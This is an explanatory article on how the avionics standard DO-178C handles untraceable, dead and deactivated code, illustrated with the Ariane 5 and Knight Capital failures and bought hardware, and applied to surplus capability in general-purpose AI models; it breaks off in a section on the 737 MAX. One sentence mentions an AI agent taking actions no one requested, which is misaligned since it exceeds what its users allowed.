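# Unintended functionality in general-purpose AI models and the avionics rule against untraceable code

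## What DO-178C requires of every piece of code

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the main document by which aviation authorities judge the software in civil aircraft. Each piece of code should trace to a written requirement. Developers remove code that does not, and they block code that they keep but do not use. The rule was developed for programs that people write line by line. A general-purpose AI model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can do far more than any one job in an aircraft requires, and nobody specified its abilities beforehand. Whether engineers can achieve the rule's aim by removing or blocking the abilities they do not need depends first on what the rule requires.

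### The guidance and its levels

RTCA, a US standards body for aviation, publishes DO-178C together with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which issues the same text as ED-12C. The first DO-178 dates from 1982. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces its history through a revision in 1985 and a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. A joint committee, told to keep the basic principles unchanged, finished the present version in November 2011. *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012), a guide to the changes, reports that the committee meant to improve the text "without raising the bar" for applicants.

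US airworthiness regulations hardly mention software, so the FAA addresses it in a 2017 advisory circular, AC 20-115D, which recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance. The European and Canadian authorities also use DO-178C. A company may propose another method, but it must persuade the authority that the method is as good.

DO-178C sets objectives, which are results that a developer must show, such as "low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements". It also describes activities that have worked well for meeting them. Developers may choose different activities if the certification authority agrees, but they may not skip an objective that applies to them.

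The objectives that apply depend on the software level, a grade from A to E. A separate safety assessment of the aircraft system determines the level, based on the worst that could happen if the software misbehaved.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
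| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or rise in workload | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that the person who checks an item is not the person who wrote it.

The increase from 26 objectives at Level D to 62 at Level C matters most for untraceable code. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the reasoning of DO-178C as an explicit argument, level by level. Their Level D argument rests on the claims that the high-level requirements properly specify what the aircraft system needs from the software and that the finished program satisfies those requirements. Level C adds the detailed requirements and source code that lie between the two, along with a measure of how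 much of the code the tests have run. At Level A, developers make the same basic claim as at Level B but must provide more evidence to increase confidence in it.

### From requirement to test

A landing-gear warning, for example, starts as a system requirement that the aircraft shall warn the crew of a low approach with the landing gear up. System designers allocate part of that job to software. The software team then writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, such as turn on the warning when the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and the gear is not down. Low-level requirements beneath these specify which altimeter to read, in what units, and what to do when the reading is bad, so that a programmer can write the source code without further information. A compiler turns the source code into executable object code, the form that runs in the aircraft. Testers write their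 test cases from the requirements.

Traceability means that developers record the links in this chain in both directions. An engineer can follow the links down from the requirements to find any that the programmers forgot to implement, or implemented without recording where. The engineer can also follow the links up from the code to find routines that trace to no requirement, and so are in the program for a reason that nobody has written down. Links also run from requirements to test cases, from test cases to the procedures that carry them out, and from procedures to results, so a reviewer can find a requirement that no one tested or a procedure that no one ran.

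DO-178C made these records a formal item, "trace data", and states explicitly that the links go both ways. But according to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, reviewers had always checked both directions in practice. DO-178C does not prescribe a format for trace data.

A trace link can exist and still be of little use to a reviewer. Some developers want to merge high-level and low-level requirements into a single layer, and they may have to justify doing so. In its guide, the FAA tells its engineers to watch for a system requirement that traces to an inordinately large number of merged requirements. Every link may be valid in such a case, but the step from the system requirement to the merged ones is too large for anyone to check.

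### What the tests leave unexecuted

Upward tracing depends on people reading the code and recording its purpose honestly. Structural coverage is a second, more mechanical check. Developers run the tests they wrote from the requirements, record which parts of the code those tests exercised, and account for any code the tests did not exercise.

An invented routine for the gear warning shows how this works. It has three low-level requirements. R1: below 1,000 feet, return a warning if the landing gear is not down; in all other cases return none. R2: if the radio altimeter is invalid, use the barometric altitude instead. R3: on an aircraft with floats, return no warning once the pilot has selected a water landing. The programmers deliver this, in the language C:

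```
 1  bool gear_warning(void) {
 2      int alt = radio_alt();
 3      if (!radio_valid()) {
 4          alt = baro_alt();
 5          if (!baro_valid())
 6              return true;
 7      }
 8      if (floats_fitted() && water_landing())
 9          return false;
10      if (bench_switch())
11          return false;
12      if (alt < 1000)
13          return !gear_down();
14      if (alt < 500)
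15          return true;
16      return false;
17  }
```

DO-178C uses three measures of coverage. Statement coverage applies at Levels A, B and C and requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Decision coverage applies at Levels A and B and requires every decision, such as the one in line 12, to come out both true and false during the tests.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, applies at Level A only. For decisions that combine several conditions, it requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Line 8 has two conditions, so three tests are enough. In the first, the aircraft has floats and the pilot has selected a water landing, so the decision is true. In the second, only the floats are missing, and in the third, only the water landing selection is missing, so the decision is false in both. Decision coverage would require only the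 true case and one false case. If both conditions were false in that one false case, the tests could pass even if a programmer had typed `||` (or) for `&&` (and), an error that the three MC/DC tests would catch.

DO-178C relaxed MC/DC slightly. DO-178B required testers to hold all the other conditions fixed while they varied one. DO-178C also allows "masking", in which other conditions may change as long as they cannot affect the result in that test. Pothon explains that this helps when the same variable appears in several conditions and the tester cannot vary one without changing the others. He suggests that the new definition is unclear, noting that the committee had to update a discussion paper to explain it.

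Suppose the testers have written three tests from R1, all on a wheeled aircraft with a working radio altimeter. The routine gives a warning at 800 feet with the gear up, and none at 800 feet with the gear down or at 2,000 feet with the gear up. All three tests pass, but lines 4, 5, 6, 9, 11 and 15 have never run.

DO-178C counts only tests that trace to a requirement towards structural coverage. Otherwise, a tester could quickly close the gap by writing tests just to reach the unexecuted lines, which would hide the problems that the measurement is meant to find. When a line stays unexecuted, somebody has to explain why. NASA's *SWE-189*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, lists four possible explanations, and the routine contains examples of all four. They match the categories that DO-178C developers use to sort their findings.

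Line 4 is there because of R2, and nobody wrote a test for R2. The test is missing and the testers add it. (An earlier check, of tests against requirements, should normally have found this already. Coverage more often exposes a requirement with a test that is too thin.)

Lines 5 and 6 turn the warning on when both altimeters fail. No requirement mentions that case, but the software has to do something when it has no altitude, so the engineers decide that the behaviour belongs in the program. They write the missing requirement and test the code against it.

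Line 11 silences the warning when a certain switch is on. A programmer added it for work on the laboratory bench and forgot to remove it. It traces to no requirement and serves no purpose on the aircraft, so it is extraneous code, and the developers remove it along with line 10. They must also remove line 15 and the test in line 14. The program can never reach line 15 because line 13 has already returned an answer for every altitude below 1,000 feet.

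R3 requires line 9 on floatplanes, but the line should never run on a wheeled aircraft. It is therefore deactivated code, which the developers may keep under certain conditions.

The coverage tool only reports the numbers of the lines that no test has reached. People have to decide whether each line implements a requirement that was never written down or is leftover code that should have been deleted. The two can look identical in the code, and a developer in a hurry could easily be tempted to invent a requirement for line 11 in order to keep it. In its guide, the FAA tells its engineers to check that applicants have put each finding in the right category.

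Coverage can also miss untraceable code. Line 10 traces to no requirement, but it ran in every test, so statement coverage alone would never have flagged it. Decision coverage would have, because the switch was never on. A plain statement that copied the altitude into an unused memory location would pass all three coverage measures, since every test would run it. Only upward tracing or a careful reader would find such code. NASA also points out that running a line in tests does not mean it has run under every circumstance.

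### Extraneous, dead and deactivated code

DO-178B used only the terms "dead code" and "deactivated code." DO-178C added "extraneous code" because dead code covers only executable object code that cannot run, and a leftover like the bench switch can run. The three terms differ in whether the code traces to a requirement and whether it can run.

| Term | Traces to a requirement? | Can it run in the aircraft? | What developers do |
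|---|---|---|---|
| Extraneous code | No | It may or may not | Remove it |
| Dead code, one kind of extraneous code | No; a development error left it there | No, in no operational configuration | Remove it |
| Deactivated code | Yes | By design never, or only in certain approved configurations | Keep it, declare it and lock it off |

The duty to remove extraneous code has one exception. According to Pothon, developers may leave such code in the source if they demonstrate that it does not exist in the executable object code and have procedures that keep it out of future releases. For example, an optimizing compiler might drop line 15, so the line would never reach the aircraft. The developers could then leave it in the source if they met both conditions.

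Other fields use the same terms more loosely. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same. The agency's coverage page describes deactivated code as untraceable to any requirement of the current system, which would make it extraneous under DO-178C. The page also allows projects to leave extraneous code untested, but advises that managers may want to make sure it cannot run by accident. The distinction matters in civil avionics because a developer may keep code that the aircraft does not use only if the code traces to a recorded requirement.

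Deactivated code comes in two categories. One is code that the developers do not intend to run in any current configuration of any certified product, such as a routine for an instrument that no approved aircraft carries yet. The other is code that runs only in certain approved configurations, such as the floatplane lines or the code for optional features that an airline can select.

Both create duties for developers, starting at the planning stage. Developers declare the deactivated code in their plans, including the Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which the authority reviews, and explain how they will prevent inadvertent activation. During design, they build a protection mechanism so that the deactivated code has no adverse effect on the active code. They then produce evidence that the deactivated code is off wherever it should be.

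In the floatplane example, such a mechanism has to withstand corruption of the configuration setting that `floats_fitted()` reads, because that setting controls whether line 9 can run. If the setting is a single bit in memory, a stray particle might flip it, which DO-178C's glossary calls a single event upset. A wheeled aircraft would then lose its gear warning on approach after one wrong selection. A more careful design might take the setting from a connector that exists only on floatplanes and compare it with a stored copy.

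DO-178B dealt with deactivated code mainly at the stage when developers put the program together and looked into coverage gaps. Pothon considers that inconsistent, since DO-178B also called for the means of disabling the code to appear in the design. DO-178C moved the subject into planning and design. According to the FAA guide, some developers had misunderstood the earlier rules and concerned themselves only with the quality of the disabling mechanism. DO-178C makes clear that they must develop the deactivated code itself to the same standard as the rest.

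If they can justify it, developers may assign a lower software level to code that will not run in any configuration, or verify it less thoroughly. They may not do this for code meant for particular configurations, because it will run on some aircraft. For lines 8 and 9, the testers set up a floatplane configuration and test R3 there until they reach the coverage required for the software level.

### Derived requirements

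Some requirements do not follow from the ones above them, which complicates tracing. They arise when a software team has to settle matters that the system designers never considered, and DO-178C calls them derived requirements. Some derived requirements trace to no higher-level requirement. Others trace to one but specify behaviour beyond what it states, and DO-178C's revised definition emphasises this extra behaviour.

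The FAA guide mentions two examples that the new text added. In the first, a monitor has to check something periodically, but the system requirements do not give a rate, so the software team chooses one. In the second, a program uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores fractions in a limited range, so the team limits how large the numbers may get. Neither decision is suspicious, but each adds behaviour to the aircraft that nobody at system level asked for.

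DO-178C therefore allows the behaviour but requires someone to review it. The team records the derived requirement and the reason it exists, and sends both to the people responsible for the system, including those who carry out the safety assessment. DO-178B did not explicitly require the team to write down the reason or pass it on.

Lines 5 and 6 of the gear routine show why outside review is useful. The programmers thought it prudent to turn on the warning if both altimeters failed. The new requirement goes to the safety assessors, who know how the aircraft flies. They notice that the warning would also sound at 35,000 feet, while the crew were dealing with a serious failure, and would continue as long as both altimeters were out. They might accept that or ask for a separate "altitude unavailable" message. Tests could not have settled whether the warning should sound, because the code does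 exactly what its requirement specifies.

Even perfect traceability shows only that the software does what its requirements ask, with some assurance that it does little else. It cannot show that the requirements are right. Holloway and Graydon point out that software might satisfy its high-level requirements perfectly and still fail to perform its intended function if those requirements do not properly reflect what the system needs. DO-178C therefore relies on a safety process that it does not itself contain.

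### Why "a ban on untraceable code" is too strong

DO-178C allows several exceptions to traceability, so calling its rules "a ban on untraceable code" is inaccurate. Extraneous code may stay in the source on the terms given above, and derived requirements may have no parent requirement. Even at Level A, where the rules are strictest, DO-178C expressly provides for code that traces to no line of source, because compilers and similar tools sometimes insert instructions. Developers of Level A software must analyse the tools' output and verify that any sequences not directly traceable to the source code are correct, but they do not have to remove them. DO-178B already contained this duty in its text, and DO-178C made it a separate objective.

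The larger correction is that DO-178C does not require developers to trace source code at Levels D and E. It sets no objectives for Level E software. At Level D, developers must show that the high-level requirements trace to the system requirements and that the program complies with the high-level requirements. DO-178B had also called for low-level requirements and source code at Level D, but applied almost none of its checks to them. DO-178C dropped those objectives, according to Pothon, mainly to make it easier to use purchased software whose makers do not supply such material. The authority no longer asks for source code as evidence at Level D, but developers must still archive everything needed to regenerate the software. Pothon expects this to need further clarification.

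Structural coverage does not apply at Level D either. A leftover like the bench switch could remain in a Level D program without breaching any objective on tracing or coverage. Level D does require a check on partitioning, the barriers that stop one program from interfering with another on the same computer. Because a failure of Level D software would have only minor effects, DO-178C requires only evidence that the program does its job and stays within its bounds.

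In effect, DO-178C requires developers to look for behaviour that nobody asked for and account for what they find, with more effort where the behaviour could do more harm. Verification should provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", which is short of proof. The document mostly doesn't explain how much confidence a given set of objectives provides, or why. Holloway and Graydon searched DO-178C and its companion volume of supporting information for reasons why meeting the objectives should be enough, and in many instances found none. Anyone who wants to apply the rule to another technology therefore has to work out for themselves what the tracing was for.

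### Neural networks and general-purpose models

The part of a neural network that people write is a short program that does little more than multiply and add long lists of numbers to turn an input, such as an image's pixels or text in numerical form, into an output. What the network does with its input depends on the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, which are set by training instead of by a programmer. The training procedure runs the network on examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A small network may have a few thousand weights and a single task. A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has billions or more, and its developers train it on so much varied text, and often images, that it can use the same weights to translate a letter, write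 a program or explain a chemical reaction. If aircraft designers assign such a model one task through written requirements, that task is its allocated function, and everything else it can do is surplus capability. Unlike the bench switch in the gear routine, which was two lines that a programmer could find and delete, surplus capability has no lines of its own, and the weights that produce it may also perform the allocated function.

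## How unneeded code failed at Ariane 5 and Knight Capital

In ordinary software, investigators can usually identify the lines that caused a failure, even when the system didn't need them, as they did in two expensive cases. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after ignition because of a function inherited from Ariane 4 that was running for no purpose. In 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million when its servers ran code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. DO-178C applied to neither system, but the official reports are detailed enough to work out how the avionics rules would have classified the code and whether they would have led anyone to find it.

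### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit containing gyroscopes and accelerometers. An on-board computer used the measurements to steer the rocket by swivelling its engine nozzles. The rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. Both ran at once so that the computer could switch to the backup if the active unit failed. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

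Before launch, alignment software in each unit calculates which way is down and which way is north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still in a known place, so the results are meaningless after liftoff. On Ariane 5, the software nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

Lions (1996), writing for the Inquiry Board he chaired, explained in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* why alignment continued in flight mode. More than ten years before the report, engineers working on earlier Ariane models had wanted a quick way to recover from a late stop in the countdown. On Ariane 4, the units entered flight mode 9 seconds before zero, and 5 seconds before zero the launcher began operations that take several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the count between those two moments, a normal realignment would take 45 minutes or more, and they could miss a short launch window.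 The engineers therefore let alignment continue for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to regain control. The feature was useful once, on flight 33 in 1989.

Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence, so the requirement did not apply to it. The project kept the feature anyway for "commonality". The board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

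The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. It converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold very large values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not reach that limit in the first 40 seconds of flight, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

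| Time from the main engine ignition command | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The units enter flight mode and the 50-second alignment period begins |
| about +7 s | Lift-off |
| +36.7 s | The conversion overflows in the backup unit, and its computer shuts down |
| about 0.05 s later | The active unit fails in the same way |
| +39 s | The rocket breaks up and its self-destruct system fires, about 4 km up |
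| +47 s | Alignment would have ended |

The overflow alone did not have to destroy the rocket. Under the specification, a unit that detected any software error had to report a failure, save a record of it and shut down its processor. This made sense for the random hardware faults the Ariane engineers had planned for, because if a part broke in one unit, the other could take over. But the overflow came from a design error, not a random fault. The backup unit had the same software and was measuring the same flight, so it had already shut down when the on-board computer needed it.

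The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limit to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air pulled the boosters from the main stage.

Engineers had looked for errors of this type and identified seven variables that could overflow during a conversion. They protected four of them. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they had to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and nobody tested the unit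 against it. Simulations of the complete flight used software models instead of the real units. The project had originally planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

### Knight Capital

In 2011 and 2012, Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its automated router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's system and sent one or more "child" orders to fill each one. The account of what went wrong comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight agreed to without admitting or denying its findings.

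The router contained an old function called Power Peg. It counted the shares Knight had traded for a parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, the firm wanted the counting step for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the router's code. Nobody retested Power Peg after the move. From then on, the function would have kept sending child orders without limit if anything had called it.

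In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors that would begin on 1 August. The firm wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting sent with an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, it installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

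When the orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes, the router responded to 212 parent orders with millions of child orders, resulting in 4 million trades of more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million on these positions. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, in its first enforcement action under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

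Knight's staff could have prevented the losses. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, the unwanted positions collected in an account that Knight had limited to $2 million, but no automatic control stopped the orders. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The flag then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

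### How DO-178C would classify the code

Ariane's alignment function was not dead code, because it was running when it failed, and it was not deactivated code, because nobody had switched it off for Ariane 5. It is harder to decide whether it was extraneous. Ariane 5 needed the code to align its inertial reference units before launch, but did not need it to keep running after lift-off. A version that stopped in time would have contained almost the same lines.

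The 50-second period traced to a requirement for Ariane 4. If the Ariane 5 team had copied that requirement into their own specification, a reviewer could have followed a complete set of links from the code to the document. The reviewer would have found the problem only by checking whether anything in the Ariane 5 launch sequence called for the feature. That check is part of DO-178C, and with no system requirement above it, the feature would have gone to the safety assessors as a derived requirement. The reason given would have been commonality with Ariane 4, which an assessor might easily have accepted. Good records alone would not have been enough, and Lions praised the programme in his foreword for the "completeness and traceability of documents".

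Power Peg is best classed as extraneous code, like the bench switch in the landing-gear routine, and should have been removed when Knight withdrew the function. It was unused for nine years, but it was not dead code because the servers could still call it. Knight had not handled it as deactivated code either, since the SEC found that the firm had taken no measures to prevent accidental activation.

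### Would the rules have caught the failures?

Both of DO-178C's main checks, upward tracing and structural coverage, would have exposed Power Peg at any time between 2003 and July 2012. Upward tracing would have led from the code to a function that Knight no longer offered. If Knight had chosen to keep Power Peg as deactivated code, it would have had to retest the code after the 2005 change, and the SEC noted that such a retest could have revealed the disabled counter.

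Tracing would not have caught the installation error. Knight intended the new version to contain no Power Peg code, so a reviewer who traced that version would have found nothing to object to. The problem was that one machine still had the old version, and a flag had different meanings in the old and new code. DO-178C addresses this risk through configuration management, which includes controlling what developers load into the equipment. According to the FAA guide, DO-178C also added the loading procedures to the index that records what makes up a software release. The SEC concluded that a simple written double-check of the installation could have prevented the losses.

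Structural coverage would probably have shown nothing unusual for Ariane. Any test of alignment on the launch pad would have run the conversion, which would then have counted as covered whatever the value. Decision coverage and MC/DC would have added little, because the engineers had not written a check on the value, so there was no untested branch to find.

DO-178C also calls for robustness tests, in which testers feed the software abnormal inputs. The FAA guide explains that these tests depend on requirements that specify the correct response to abnormal conditions. Ariane's specification required the unit to shut down after a software error. A tester who simulated a very high horizontal velocity would have seen the unit shut down as specified, and could have recorded a pass. The tester might also have asked what the backup would do.

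The rules on reused software would have given the engineers a better chance. Under DO-178C, developers who want credit for a program's record in service must show that the record is relevant to its new use. Leveson goes further in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, arguing that a change of environment makes all previous experience with the software irrelevant to its safety. Either way, someone would have had to compare Ariane 4's trajectory with Ariane 5's, which the project partners had left out of the specification. Developers following the avionics rules would very probably have removed Power Peg, but they might well have kept the alignment function.

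### Changed environments and unplanned activation

Unneeded code caused harm in different ways in the two failures. Ariane's alignment function ran on every flight, as its designers intended, and became dangerous when the rocket changed. A lock against accidental activation would therefore not have helped. The engineers needed to find the code's assumptions and test them against the new flight conditions, or stop the function at lift-off. At Knight, nobody meant the harmful code to run, and the firm could have prevented the failure by deleting the code everywhere or making sure that no order could start it.

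An unneeded function that is running can also fail because someone gives it bad data. Leveson describes the loss of a US military satellite in 1999 after the launcher's upper stage put it in an unusable orbit. The upper-stage software included a filter for roll measurements that the satellite's manufacturer had found unnecessary, but the project kept it for "consistency". An engineer entered a wrong constant, which made the filter reduce the roll measurements to zero. As with Ariane, preventing unused code from running would not have helped, because the filter was in use.

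Accidentally activating code can become more dangerous the longer the code lies idle. If an order had started Power Peg in 2003, the function would still have stopped once it had filled the order. The 2005 change removed that limit, and nobody discovered the fault because nobody was using the function. Part of Knight's loss therefore also came from a changed environment, in this case the surrounding program.

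The Ariane board recommended switching off the alignment function immediately after lift-off and, more generally, running no software function in flight "unless it is needed". The recommendation is stricter than a rule requiring trace links, because it would have applied to the alignment function even if its trace links had been complete. It would not have covered Power Peg before August 2012, when the code was present but not running.

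Removing a function has its own risks. The Ariane engineers had a sensible reason to leave working software alone, and Leveson agrees that changes often introduce errors. But she objects that the projects she studied did not properly weigh this risk against the risk of running functions they did not need. NASA advises developers to check that no other process uses dead code before deleting it. At Knight, another application needed Power Peg's counter, so carelessly deleting the whole function in 2005 could have broken something the firm still used.

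Surplus capability in a general-purpose model can cause harm in both ways. The model may receive inputs in service that its developers never tested, and it may use an unintended ability, as when an AI agent takes actions that no one requested. A single flag activated Power Peg, and Knight could have retired that flag along with the code. A language model has no equivalent flag, because the text input used to assign its task can also trigger anything else it is able to do.

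## How avionics accepts bought components with unused features

The Ariane board wanted no function to run in flight unless the mission needed it. An aircraft maker cannot meet that standard by deleting unneeded functions from a computer chip it buys, because the manufacturer designed the chip for many customers and fixed its circuits before the sale. A modern processor may contain a graphics unit, several network ports and more cores (the units that execute programs) than the buyer needs. Aviation authorities still accept such chips under certain conditions. The unused parts resemble surplus capability more closely than deactivated code does, because nobody at the aircraft company wrote a requirement for them.

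DO-254, the hardware counterpart of DO-178C, dates from 2000, when a single chip usually did much less. The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-152A, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022), adds objectives for "commercial off-the-shelf" devices, meaning chips that a supplier develops for a wide range of customers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a parallel text, *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) cover processors with several active cores and contain nearly the same objectives. The guidance applies at Levels A to C, and companies may propose other ways to comply.

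### Idle parts of a processor

Suppose a company buys a four-core processor to run the landing-gear warning on one core and a moving map on another. The company also needs the memory controller and one network port. It does not need the other two cores, the USB controller or a power-saving feature that slows the chip when its workload is light.

The company first decides whether the chip is complex, and it has to consider every function, including those it doesn't intend to use. A multicore processor always counts as complex. The FAA concedes that nobody can practically verify every configuration of a complex chip, and that its potential failures are hard to identify. The remaining objectives substitute for that complete verification.

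When choosing the chip, the company needs access to the manual, the datasheet, the list of known errors and news of any changes the manufacturer makes. At Levels A and B it must also consider whether the chip is mature, which to the FAA means a low risk of "an unintended function or misbehavior". The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) suggests looking at how long the chip has been in service, how many the manufacturer has sold and whether the rate of newly discovered errors is falling, but it sets no numerical targets.

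The company then defines how it will use the chip, listing the used and unused functions and every setting, timing limit and usage rule that the used ones depend on. It records how it will turn off each unused function, either inside the chip or outside it. For example, it might stop the USB controller's clock through a setting, or design the circuit board so that the controller never gets power. It also records how it will prevent unused functions from turning on, or used functions from turning off, by accident.

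At Levels A and B, the company must show that the unused functions do not compromise the integrity or availability of the used ones. The FAA recommends turning each unused function off, and verifying that this works, "when available". A function that cannot be turned off can therefore stay if the company can show by other means that it does no harm. This is less strict than the software rule, which requires developers who keep deactivated code to show how they developed it. The company in this example usually cannot find out how the manufacturer designed the USB controller, and only has to show that the controller does not interfere with the rest of the chip.

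### Settings, known errors and interference

If a switch is a value stored in the chip, anything that changes the value can operate the switch. The company therefore identifies its "critical configuration settings", the ones that could stop the hardware from performing its intended function if accidentally changed. At Levels A and B, it must develop and verify a response to such a change. A program might compare the settings with a stored copy several times a second and restart the processor if they differ. But the company decides which settings are critical, so any setting it overlooks gets no protection.

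On a multicore processor, the relevant settings include which cores are active, how fast they run, how they share memory and whether the power-saving feature may slow a core down. The FAA notes that slowing might be undesirable for a core that runs safety-critical software.

Manufacturers publish errata, lists of defects found in chips already on sale. The company assesses the errata that bear on its own use, works around the defects and verifies the workarounds. Errata about unused functions can matter too. If the USB controller could corrupt network traffic on waking from sleep, the company would need to know even though it never plans to use USB. The FAA expects access to errata before and after certification, for the whole life of the product.

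Some chips also contain microcode, built-in instructions that control the circuits. If the manufacturer tested the microcode with the chip and controls its versions, the FAA treats it as part of the chip. A buyer who modifies the microcode must justify it separately.

Two programs on different cores can interfere with each other even if they exchange no data. For example, while the map is loading terrain, the gear warning may have to wait for the shared memory and finish too late. The company has to find these "interference channels" and verify that it has dealt with each one, except for any that cannot affect the software in the final configuration. It also checks that the programs together never need more than the processor can supply. Since manufacturers keep the internal mechanisms secret, the FAA considers simulation less likely to reveal problems than tests on the real processor with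 everything running. At Level C, a company may sometimes skip the interference analysis, but then it cannot test the affected programs separately.

The FAA acknowledges that all this may still miss something. Its guidance warns that features of a multicore processor "may therefore contain unintended functionality" and suggests an independent "safety net" to detect failures and contain them within the equipment. In the example, a separate chip could restart the computer whenever the gear warning missed its deadline. This would work whatever the cause of the delay, so the designers would not have to predict it.

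The authorities also offer no general guidance on some features. In their multicore texts, they assume that each program stays on the core it received at start-up. A company that wants programs to move between cores in flight has to make its own case, for instance by limiting the system to a few arrangements it has approved beforehand. The FAA also omits simultaneous multithreading, in which one core runs several streams of instructions at once, because the industry and the authorities do not yet know enough about it. EASA also omits it, reasoning that the issue is not specific to multicore processors, but adds that the omission is not an exemption.

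### Bought designs and reused software

Companies also buy designs for parts of a chip and build them into their own chips. The FAA is stricter about these designs because the buyer completes them and has more control over the result. The buyer must make sure that unused functions are off and do not interfere with the used ones. It also writes derived requirements for turning them off. The mechanism that turns a function off therefore serves a requirement that testers can check like any other, even though the function itself still serves no requirement of the aircraft.

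Suppliers often provide incomplete evidence. The FAA warns of missing documentation, insufficient testing and a mismatch between the supplier's intended use and the buyer's. A research report for the FAA (2017) notes that the development data for bought components remain proprietary. Buyers of design blocks fill the gaps with their own work. A buyer may only have to show that it integrated the block correctly if the supplier provides detailed test results, but it has much more to do if the supplier is new and has little documentation.

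If a company cannot measure coverage for a bought block at Level A or B, the FAA accepts a safety analysis instead. The company identifies the parts of the block where a design error could affect a critical function, without trying to account for every element. It then adds requirements, protective features or tests for any risk not already covered.

Reused software poses the same problem. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, a design principle in its software handbook, gives several examples. An operating system may include functions that nothing on the mission calls, such as those for semaphores, which programs use to take turns with a shared resource. Libraries from earlier missions bring features that the new mission does not require. Test commands that deliberately create memory errors may remain in the flight software. Missions usually verify only what their own requirements call for, so such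 code tends to go untested.

NASA prefers to eliminate unneeded code but accepts that this is sometimes impractical. Engineers describe what the code does, compare the risks of keeping and removing it, and justify whatever they keep. They start this analysis early in the project and present it again at successive reviews. This gives them an inventory of unneeded code with a reason listed for each item.

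In civil aircraft, a buyer cannot trace a library that comes without detailed requirements or source code. Above Level D, the buyer therefore needs the missing evidence or an acceptable substitute.

### What experience in service can support

One possible substitute is product service history, the record of how a program has performed in use. According to the FAA's guide to DO-178C, the document lists this history among its "Alternative Methods" and gives separate guidance on whether it is relevant, whether there is enough of it, and how people collected and analysed the problem reports.

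When a company relies on the earlier use of a bought design block, the FAA asks it to consider "the equivalence of the usage domain", meaning whether earlier users ran the block in the same way and under the same conditions. The FAA warns that this may be difficult to show.

For the same reason, a program's service history is no evidence that a function that was off is reliable. If a program has run for a million hours without failing, and its failure rate is constant, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about three per million hours. That calculation depends on hours of operation, and a function that was off throughout has none, so the record puts no upper bound on how often it would fail. Knight's years of running with Power Peg off, for instance, did not reveal that the function had lost its limit on orders.

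A record of a million hours with a function off is still some evidence that the switch keeps it off and that the rest of the program works without it. A company that wants to keep the function off in similar conditions could reasonably use that evidence. If it later wants to turn the function on, it needs new evidence.

### The 737 MAX "AOA Disagree" alert

A faulty switch can also turn off something that an aircraft is supposed to have. The Boeing 737 MAX airliner, which entered service in 2017, has two sensors that measure angle of attack (AOA), the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to its manuals, an "AOA Disagree" alert appears if the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Boeing's design requirements made the alert standard on every aircraft, according to a company statement reproduced by ASDNews (2019). Airlines could also buy a separate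 indicator that displayed the angle.

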